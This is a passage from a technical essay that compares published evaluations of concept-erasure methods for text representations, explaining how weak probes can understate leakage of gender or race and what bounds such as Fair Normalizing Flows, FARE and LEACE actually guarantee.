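| Dial-Sentiment, fine-tuned BERT, race | 8.2 | 0.2 | – | 13 |
| Dial-Mention, fine-tuned BERT, race | 21.7 | 0.3 | – | 12 |
| Biographies, frozen BERT, gender | – | 1.7 | – | 8 |
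| Dial-Sentiment, frozen BERT, race | – | – | – | 9 |
| Dial-Mention, frozen BERT, race | – | – | – | 12 |
| Dial tweets, DeepMoji vectors, race | – | 4.2 | 4.0 | – |

The first two AdS figures are F1 scores minus 50%. The AdS figure for Dial-Mention and FaRM's figures for fine-tuned BERT are the distances the FaRM paper reports between the probe's F1 and the larger group's share of the data. The paper gives these distances without a sign, which can mislead. It lists AdS as 5.2 points from the baseline on Dial-Sentiment, but the F1 of 58.2% is below the larger group's share of about 63%. An F1 averaged over two groups should be compared with 50%, so AdS leaked about eight points there.

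FaRM's results on tweets changed the most. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's probes predicted race with accuracy within 0.3 points of the baseline on both Dial datasets, but Akbari and colleagues found at least 12 points of leakage in every earlier method, including FaRM. On another collection of tweets, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi had reported a distance of exactly 0.0 from the baseline in all six tests of FaRM for gender and age. A probe that gives every tweet the most common label has an accuracy equal to the majority share, so these probes had probably learned nothing.

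Points above chance are hard to compare between datasets because the groups have different sizes. The results for fine-tuned BERT imply a statistical distance D between the groups of at least 0.24 on Dial-Mention, 0.35 on Dial-Sentiment and 0.30 on the biographies. Leakage was therefore worst on Dial-Sentiment, although accuracy was furthest above chance on the biographies.

These figures are lower bounds on leakage from the vectors that Akbari and colleagues tested, but they may overstate how much the methods leak when their developers train them. Dividing total running time by time per epoch implies that Akbari and colleagues trained FaRM for 25 epochs on the biographies and KRaM for 50. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi noted that stopping FaRM early left significant gender leakage, and Simai and colleagues found the same with their own eraser. On vectors from GPT-2, an older language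 model, FaRM and KRaM destroyed nearly all the information about occupation, possibly because settings chosen for BERT don't suit other models.

Akbari and colleagues also had a reason to emphasize leakage in rival methods, because Obliviator's main claimed advantage is stronger erasure. Obliviator minimizes dependence measured with Gaussian kernels, and seven of the ten probe runs used Gaussian-kernel classifiers, so the evaluation may favor their method. This could affect the ranking, but it doesn't invalidate the leaks the probes found.

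### An evaluation that found strong erasure

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger reached a more favorable conclusion. They implemented FaRM and KRaM again, using erasure networks with the same number of layers as FaRM's original ones, and wrote that both achieve strong erasure but destroy a lot of other information about gender-related data. They trained scikit-learn's network as the probe, with a lower learning rate and fewer epochs than the default, and reported the mean of five runs:

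| Data | Chance level | FaRM, original paper | FaRM, re-run | KRaM, original paper | KRaM, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, gender | 50% | 53.9% | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.7% |
| Biographies, frozen BERT, gender | 53.5% | 55.6% | 58.8% | – | 56.4% |
| Dial tweets, DeepMoji vectors, race | 50% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 53.7% |

None of these results shows complete erasure. With nearly 100,000 test biographies, FaRM's 58.8% is more than 30 standard errors above chance, and KRaM's 56.4% is about 18 standard errors above. Part of the disagreement with Akbari and colleagues is therefore about what counts as strong erasure.

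The two studies also used different data and representations. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested only frozen vectors, whereas Akbari and colleagues found their largest gaps in accuracy on the biographies and Dial-Sentiment with fine-tuned BERT. Saillenfest and Lemberger's tweets were balanced by race and represented as 300-number vectors from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. Akbari and colleagues used 768-number BERT vectors for the comparison with earlier methods, and 63% of Dial-Sentiment comes from one group. The only close match between the studies is frozen BERT on the biographies, where FaRM scored 58.8% and KRaM 56.4% in Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests, while every earlier method scored at least about 62% in those of Akbari and colleagues.

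The probes in the 2025 study made 20 passes through the 260,000 training biographies in batches of 512, which gives about 10,000 weight updates, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The default settings allow about 25 times as many updates at ten times the learning rate. The Adam optimizer moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so no weight could move by much more than 1 in the whole run.

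The limit is tighter on the word vectors. With 10,777 training words, the probe made at most 440 updates, and each weight could move by about 0.04. Weights in such a network start at random values between about −0.12 and 0.12. Changes this small were enough for the probe to score 100% on the gender of unerased words, but they may be too small for it to detect faint gender information left after erasure. Reducing the batch size or raising the learning rate would have been an easy way to check this.

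Shorter probe training doesn't explain every difference. FaRM's gender accuracy on the biographies was 3.2 points higher in the re-run than in the original paper, although the new probe had less training. Occupation accuracy was almost the same, at 55.6% and 55.8%. The re-run may have erased less, or the original probe may have overfitted, as its long codes suggest. On the word vectors, the re-run of FaRM kept 295 independent directions, compared with 247 in the original, so the two versions weren't equivalent.

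Saillenfest and Lemberger also had different incentives from Akbari and colleagues. They promoted their method, LEOPARD, mainly as a way to preserve more information at a similar level of erasure, since it removes some directions from the vectors and leaves the rest unchanged. A lenient probe doesn't hurt that argument, because it makes LEOPARD's erasure look successful too.

### The occupation classifier as a probe

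The published figures contain another test for gender leakage, which needs no gender probe. Researchers often train a classifier to predict occupation from the erased vectors, then compare how often it predicts each occupation for women and for men. If the vectors were independent of gender, the two sets of predictions would have the same distribution. Let G be the sum, over all occupations, of the absolute difference between the two shares. Since the predictions depend only on the vectors, they can't separate the groups better than the vectors themselves do, so

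D ≥ G/2

An attacker could guess "woman" whenever the predicted occupation is more common among women. On balanced groups, this guess would be right with probability (1 + G/2)/2. On a test set of this size, sampling noise alone would produce a G of at most about 0.03.

Saillenfest and Lemberger report G directly. Akbari and colleagues report an average over the 28 occupations, which has to be multiplied by 28. This conversion gives G = 0.57 for the unerased BERT vectors, the same value that the 2025 study reports. The table compares the minimum D implied by the gender probe with the minimum implied by the occupation predictions, both for frozen BERT:

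| Erased vectors | Gender probe's accuracy | Minimum D from the gender probe | G | Minimum D from predicted occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaRM, re-run by Saillenfest and Lemberger | 58.8% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| KRaM, re-run by Saillenfest and Lemberger | 56.4% | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Obliviator, tested by Akbari and colleagues | near chance | near 0 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

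In every row, an occupation classifier that never saw a gender label gives stronger evidence of leakage than the gender probe. This is probably because occupation is a strong signal that is easy to learn, while the gender probe has to find a weak one. LEOPARD's gender probe was within a point of chance, but guessing gender from predicted occupation alone would give 57% accuracy on balanced groups.

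The Obliviator row is the most surprising, since Akbari and colleagues conclude that their method consistently achieves full erasure and note that G should go to zero under independence. They label the figure "after erasure" but don't say which stage of erasure it describes. If it describes vectors on which their probes scored at chance, those probes missed a leak that would let an attacker guess gender correctly at least 57% of the time on the whole collection and about 60% on balanced groups. If it describes an earlier stage, there is no contradiction. Their Dial-Mention results don't have this problem, since the same calculation gives a minimum D of less than 0.01.

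The same test applies to fine-tuned BERT. After AdS and FaRM, a probe predicted occupation with an F1 of 99.9%, compared with 74.3% for BERT before fine-tuning. This suggests that the text still named the occupation or that the encoder had trained on the test biographies. G was 0.45 for AdS and 0.42 for FaRM, so predicted occupation alone reveals gender with about 61% accuracy on balanced groups. No eraser could prevent this while preserving occupation so well. The published gender F1 of 57.1% for AdS is lower than a probe could achieve from the occupation predictions alone.

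FaRM's test on skewed tweets has a similar problem. With the same 80% imbalance between sentiment and race that Elazar and Goldberg used, the race probe scored 52.1%. But the sentiment classifier's predictions differed between the groups by G = 0.22, so guessing race from predicted sentiment would be right 55.5% of the time. If both figures come from the same test tweets, the race probe's gain over chance was less than half of what predicted sentiment alone provides.

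### How much of each difference comes from the probe

The census results are the clearest case. The attacks used the same representations, so the probe and its preprocessing account for the full increases of 8, 35 and 13 points. Only the comparison with Fair Normalizing Flows depends on how well Balunović and colleagues tuned the competing methods.

The choice of probe probably explains most of the disagreement between the two later studies about frozen BERT on the biographies. Akbari and colleagues' result for the best earlier method, eight points above chance, implies a D of at least 0.17. Saillenfest and Lemberger's own occupation predictions imply at least 0.17 for FaRM and 0.14 for KRaM, so the leaks are of similar size once we use the stronger evidence from each study. The other choices matter less. Reporting the highest of ten runs instead of an average adds roughly a quarter of a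 point by luck on a test set this large. The 2025 study used about 98% of the original biographies, a change too small to matter much. Re-implementation matters more than either of these, since FaRM's gender accuracy moved by 3.2 points between the original paper and the re-run.

A similar judgment isn't possible for the tweets. FaRM leaked about four points on DeepMoji vectors in both the original paper and the re-run, and every earlier method leaked at least nine points on BERT vectors. The difference could come from the encoder, the balance of the groups, the training of the eraser, or the probe, and the two studies share no experiment that would separate these causes.

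Fine-tuned BERT is an intermediate case. On the Dial datasets, the leakage measured for FaRM rose from almost none to at least 12 points. Probe failure probably contributed, since some probes scored exactly at the baseline on other tweets, but Akbari and colleagues may also have trained FaRM less thoroughly than its developers did. They didn't publish the score of scikit-learn's default probe on their versions of the vectors, which would have shown how much of the increase came from the attack. On the biographies, the increase was smaller, from the 7.4 points found by FaRM's own probe to at least 14, and the occupation labels alone account for a large part of the leakage.

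A direct comparison would take little work because AdS, FaRM, LEOPARD and Obliviator all have public code. One researcher could save each method's erased vectors, run every paper's probe on all of them, and put the scores in a single table. The table would show which differences in scores come from the probes and which come from the erasers and their training.

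## Bounds that hold for every probe, and how to word a claim

A few methods give an upper bound on leakage, which failed probes never do. These methods restrict the encoder so that researchers can calculate, or at least bound, how well the best possible classifier would perform. The upper bound is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

### Fair Normalizing Flows

Balunović and colleagues designed Fair Normalizing Flows, the method that leaked least in their census tests, so that they could write down the optimal classifier instead of training one. Writing it down requires the density of each group's representations. Nobody can calculate these densities for an ordinary neural encoder, because many inputs may share a representation and the calculation would have to include them all.

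The method therefore uses two invertible encoders, one for each group. Every representation then corresponds to exactly one possible woman's input and one possible man's input, and its density within a group is

density of z = density of the input that produced z × stretch

where the stretch is the factor by which the inverse encoder expands the space around z. If an encoder halves a number, the same people occupy half the space, so the density doubles.

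When both densities are known, the designer encodes n women and n men, applies the optimal rule to each, and compares how often the rule outputs "woman" in the two groups. The difference estimates the statistical distance D. To be 95% confident that the true D exceeds the estimate by at most 0.05, the designer needs an n of about 3,500, and for 0.01 an n of about 87,400. These sample sizes don't depend on the length of the vectors, because no probe has to learn a rule from the sample. On balanced groups, no probe can have an accuracy above (1 + D)/2, so a D of 0.10 limits every probe to 55%.

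For data made up of categories, such as census records, the best invertible encoding needs no training. Balunović and colleagues rank the possible records by how common they are among women, do the same for men, and give records of equal rank the same representation. Suppose there are three kinds of record, A, B and C:

| Representation | Women's record | Men's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (50%) | B (45%) |
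| 2 | B (30%) | C (35%) |
| 3 | C (20%) | A (20%) |

In the original records, D is 0.30, since 50% of women and 20% of men have record A. After encoding, D is 0.05 and no probe can exceed 52.5% accuracy. But the encoding also makes women with record A and men with record B look alike, which may reduce performance on the useful task. The encoder also needs to know the group of every person it processes.

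A ceiling need not be close to chance. On the Adult census data, the calculated ceiling was 61.12%, and the trained attack scored 59.56%. On a set of health records, the method reduced D from 0.99 to 0.31, which still allows an accuracy of up to 65.5%.

### What the ceiling rests on

These bounds require the densities of the original inputs, which Balunović and colleagues had to estimate. Suppose the owner believes that women's values follow a normal distribution around 1 and men's around −1, both with variance 1. If that is right, subtracting 1 from the women's values and adding 1 to the men's makes the groups identical, so the owner calculates a ceiling of 50% on any probe's accuracy. If the women's true center is 1.2, the best possible accuracy is 54%.

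Such errors add up over many dimensions. With 768 independent numbers and 10,000 people per group, an owner who estimates the centers this way would calculate a ceiling of 50%, but the true best accuracy would be about 57.8%. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each estimated distribution is within a statistical distance e of the true one, D can be at most 2e larger than calculated. They add that the exact constants are often intractable, so in practice the owner doesn't know e.

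A network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on the representations to check the calculated ceilings, had accuracy at or below them. This is encouraging, but the check is also a probing experiment, and a weak probe would stay below even a ceiling that was too low.

Balunović and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data, which they simplified to make density estimation easier. They kept seven categorical columns of the Adult data, which lowered a network's accuracy at predicting income from 85.0% to 84.4%. Simplifying the health records lowered accuracy by four points. The researchers suggest that regulators could set rules for estimating densities, and note that the effects of poor estimates are "still largely unexplored", particularly in high dimensions. A ceiling on probe accuracy for BERT's vectors would therefore need much better evidence about the densities than one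 for census records.

### Counting instead of estimating densities

In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) criticized Fair Normalizing Flows for depending on density estimates, which are reliable only under restrictive assumptions such as smoothness. They also objected to earlier bounds that replace the optimal adversary with a small trained network. They wanted a certificate that holds with high probability for the data at hand, assumes nothing about the distribution or the downstream classifier, and gives a useful number on real data.

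Their encoder is a decision tree that maps every input to one of k fixed representations. The owner can then count how many women and men receive each one, compute confidence intervals for the shares, and use them to bound the accuracy of the optimal adversary.

A simpler calculation than theirs shows the cost of a large k. A classifier can answer "woman" for any subset of the k representations, so there are 2^k possible rules. If the owner fixes the tree first and then counts n new people from each group, then with 95% confidence D exceeds its measured value by at most

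√((k × ln 2 + 3.0) / n)

With 5,000 people per group and a measured D of 0.10:

| Number of representations | Upper limit on D | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 56.7% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 61.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 73.7% |

The guarantee requires only a representative sample, without a density estimate or a trained adversary. But a small number of distinct representations can't preserve much detail about a biography, and a large number makes the bound loose.

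### The high-confidence method of 2025

In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the data owner limit unfairness in advance. They measure unfairness as the difference between the shares of women and men who receive a positive prediction, and D is the largest difference that any downstream classifier can produce. The owner picks a limit ε and an error probability δ, and the method should return an encoder whose D exceeds ε with probability at most δ. With ε = 0.08, the guarantee would limit every gender probe to 54% accuracy on groups of equal size.

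The procedure splits the training data into a large part and a small one, 90% and 10% in the experiments. It trains an encoder on the large part, using a rough adversary that takes one to ten steps for each new version of the encoder. It then freezes the encoder and trains a separate adversary on the same data. It runs this adversary on the small part and calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If the whole interval lies within ε of zero, it returns the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't test a second candidate, because repeated tests would eventually let a bad encoder pass by luck.

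The proof assumes that the adversary is optimal. Let A be the difference that the trained adversary produces between the groups. The test limits A, so the owner can conclude only that

D ≤ ε + (D − A)

with confidence 1 − δ. The guarantee weakens by exactly the adversary's shortfall, D − A, which nobody knows. The confidence level covers sampling noise in the small part of the data and says nothing about failed training. In the extreme case, an adversary that gives everyone the same answer produces a difference of zero with no variation, and the encoder passes at any ε.

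The Gaussian leak from the sample-size section, with s = 0.25 in 768 dimensions, shows less extreme cases. Its D is 0.197, so an owner who sets ε = 0.16 should reject it. If δ is 0.1 and the test uses 2,500 examples, half from each group, a mean-difference adversary gives these results:

| Adversary's training examples | Average A | Share of tests that the encoder passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 | almost all |
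| 10,000 | 0.133 | about 39% |
| 100,000 | 0.187 | about 0.1% |
| Optimal adversary | 0.197 | about 0.02% |

The guarantee is that a bad encoder passes at most 10% of the time. With 10,000 training examples, it would pass about four times that often.

Lack of data was probably a minor problem in the published experiments. The representations had 50 or 100 dimensions, and on the Adult data the adversary had about 22,000 training examples. That is enough to find a D of 0.194 out of 0.197 for the same leak in 50 dimensions. An unsuitable network or poor training could still cause a shortfall of any size.

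Luo and colleagues assume an optimal adversary, which they approximate with an independently trained model. They found this sufficient in practice. They trained 20 encoders for each setting, and D appeared to exceed ε in at most 10% of them, even when the downstream task was to predict the sensitive attribute. But they measured these violations with trained networks, which could miss the same leaks as the adversary. Twenty encoders is also a small sample, since even with no violations the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

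They also tried a version without an adversary, which limits the mutual information between the representation and the group, but it was too strict to be useful. In an example from earlier work, the owner wants a difference of at most 0.15 between the groups. The bound requires the mutual information to fall to 0.0025, although 0.035 would have been enough. In the same appendix they reject a tighter bound because it needs a well-trained adversary and would be too low if the adversary underperformed, an objection that applies equally to their main method.

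An owner can reduce the risk without changing the procedure. Because the small part of the data stays untouched until the final test, the owner can search many kinds of adversary on the large part and test only the one that does best there. The owner could then plant signals of known strength to estimate the shortfall, at least for leaks of the same shapes as the planted signals.

### Guarantees against linear probes

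*LEACE* doesn't require densities or a trained adversary, but its guarantee covers only linear probes and is exact only on the sample used to fit the eraser. Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness separately for a population and for a finite dataset, and leave precise bounds for the finite case to future research.

Whether a linear guarantee is enough depends on who will use the vectors. LEACE is meant to limit what a particular model can do with a concept, and an owner who controls that model can check that it is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the protection carries over to the predictions of a linear classifier with two answers, if it uses only two levels of confidence, and show that the protection can fail with more answers. An owner who sells the vectors cannot control what models buyers train on them.

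Even against linear probes, the guarantee may fail within a subgroup. Suppose that 80% of women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the reverse is true for men. An eraser makes the overall averages of one number equal, but keeps nurses one unit above surgeons:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Men | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

No linear probe can beat guessing on the full dataset, but within either occupation women score 0.6 lower than men on average, so anyone who knows a person's occupation can predict gender from the number. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if the task and the concept are associated, an eraser can't equalize the averages both overall and within each task group without also removing the linear signal for the task. Its main test case is chest X-rays, where the task is to diagnose a collapsed lung and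 the concept is whether the patient has a chest tube. After LEACE, an attack on all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but an attack could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

### A guarantee that training may not reach

Simai and colleagues offer a guarantee against all probes. Their encoder produces an erased vector, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from that vector and the concept label. If the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the erased vector is statistically independent of the concept, then no probe can recover the concept from the erased vector, and the vector keeps all the other information in the original. The proof also assumes that this other information is independent of the concept. That assumption fails when the concept is gender and the other information includes occupation, because the two are not independent.

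The theorem mainly concerns how much other information survives. It adds little about erasure, because independence already means that no probe can do better than chance. The results for imperfect training also cover only preservation, and they don't bound leakage when independence holds approximately.

Simai and colleagues state that the guarantees apply to representations that meet the conditions, and that finite training "is not guaranteed to reach the ideal population conditions". Their independence tests show that training didn't reach those conditions on the two Twitter datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to those representations, so the evidence for erasure has to come from the probes and the dependence test.

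One of their side experiments shows why a low score can't substitute for such a condition. They compared ways of steering a language model away from toxic text, including an existing method that matches the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic vectors. Newly trained probes detected toxicity in the altered vectors with 71.3% accuracy. After the researchers applied the exact inverse of the alteration, newly trained probes scored 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched vectors. Applying a fixed invertible function to vectors can't add information, so the first probes had missed a signal that was still present in the altered vectors.

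### Three ways to word a claim

A claim about erasure can be much stronger than the evidence for it. The strongest wording is:

> The erased vectors contain no information about gender.

This claim needs a proof that women's and men's vectors have the same distribution. Experiments alone can't establish that, because a small enough leak could go undetected in any finite sample. None of the methods above supports the claim for real data. Fair Normalizing Flows supports a weaker one for the census records: "If our density estimates are accurate, no classifier can predict sex with more than about 61% accuracy on balanced groups."

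Most published experiments could support a sentence of this kind:

> The best of our 20 probes, chosen on validation data, predicted gender correctly for 50.8% of 1,000 new biographies, half of them about women.

The evidence comes from fresh probes trained on frozen vectors and a test set that was not used to choose among them. The 95% confidence interval, 47.7% to 53.9%, is for the accuracy of the chosen probe alone, though a reader could easily mistake it for a limit on leakage.

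With planted signals, the experimenter can say how sensitive the search was:

> We found no leak. The same procedure detected 80% of planted leaks that allow 57.8% accuracy. Smaller leaks, or leaks of another shape, may remain.

The figures come from the earlier example with 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The experimenter can write this sentence only after rerunning the full search on planted signals. It should name the shapes of those signals, even if the only one was a linear shift.

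When a probe beats chance, the claim should give its accuracy instead of an adjective. For the biographies, Simai and colleagues could have written that their strongest probe predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always answering "man". Readers can then judge whether that is close enough to chance.

### What to report

The entries below are invented, for a test on biographies with balanced groups:

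| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Erased vectors | One encoder, frozen before probing; chosen from five seeds with a separate set of probes |
| Data for the probe | 10,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test biographies, none used to fit the eraser, no person in two sets |
| Chance level | 50% overall and within each occupation |
| Probe families | Linear, networks with one to five hidden layers, Gaussian kernel, nearest neighbors; inputs both raw and rescaled |
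| Search budget | 20 settings per family, with the range of each; 20 training runs for the eraser |
| Restarts | Three per setting, keeping the best validation accuracy |
| Stopping rule | 200 epochs with no early stopping, repeated with 400 |
| Learning curve | Test accuracy with 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 training examples |
| Result | Test accuracy of the best probe in each family, with standard errors |
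| Detection limit | Smallest planted leak found in 80% of runs, for each shape |

The same details matter for a guarantee that depends on a trained adversary. Luo and colleagues describe the data splits, the error probability and the number of trials in their paper, but leave the detailed settings to configuration files in their code. These include the adversary's learning rate, which affects how far the true D can exceed the promised limit.
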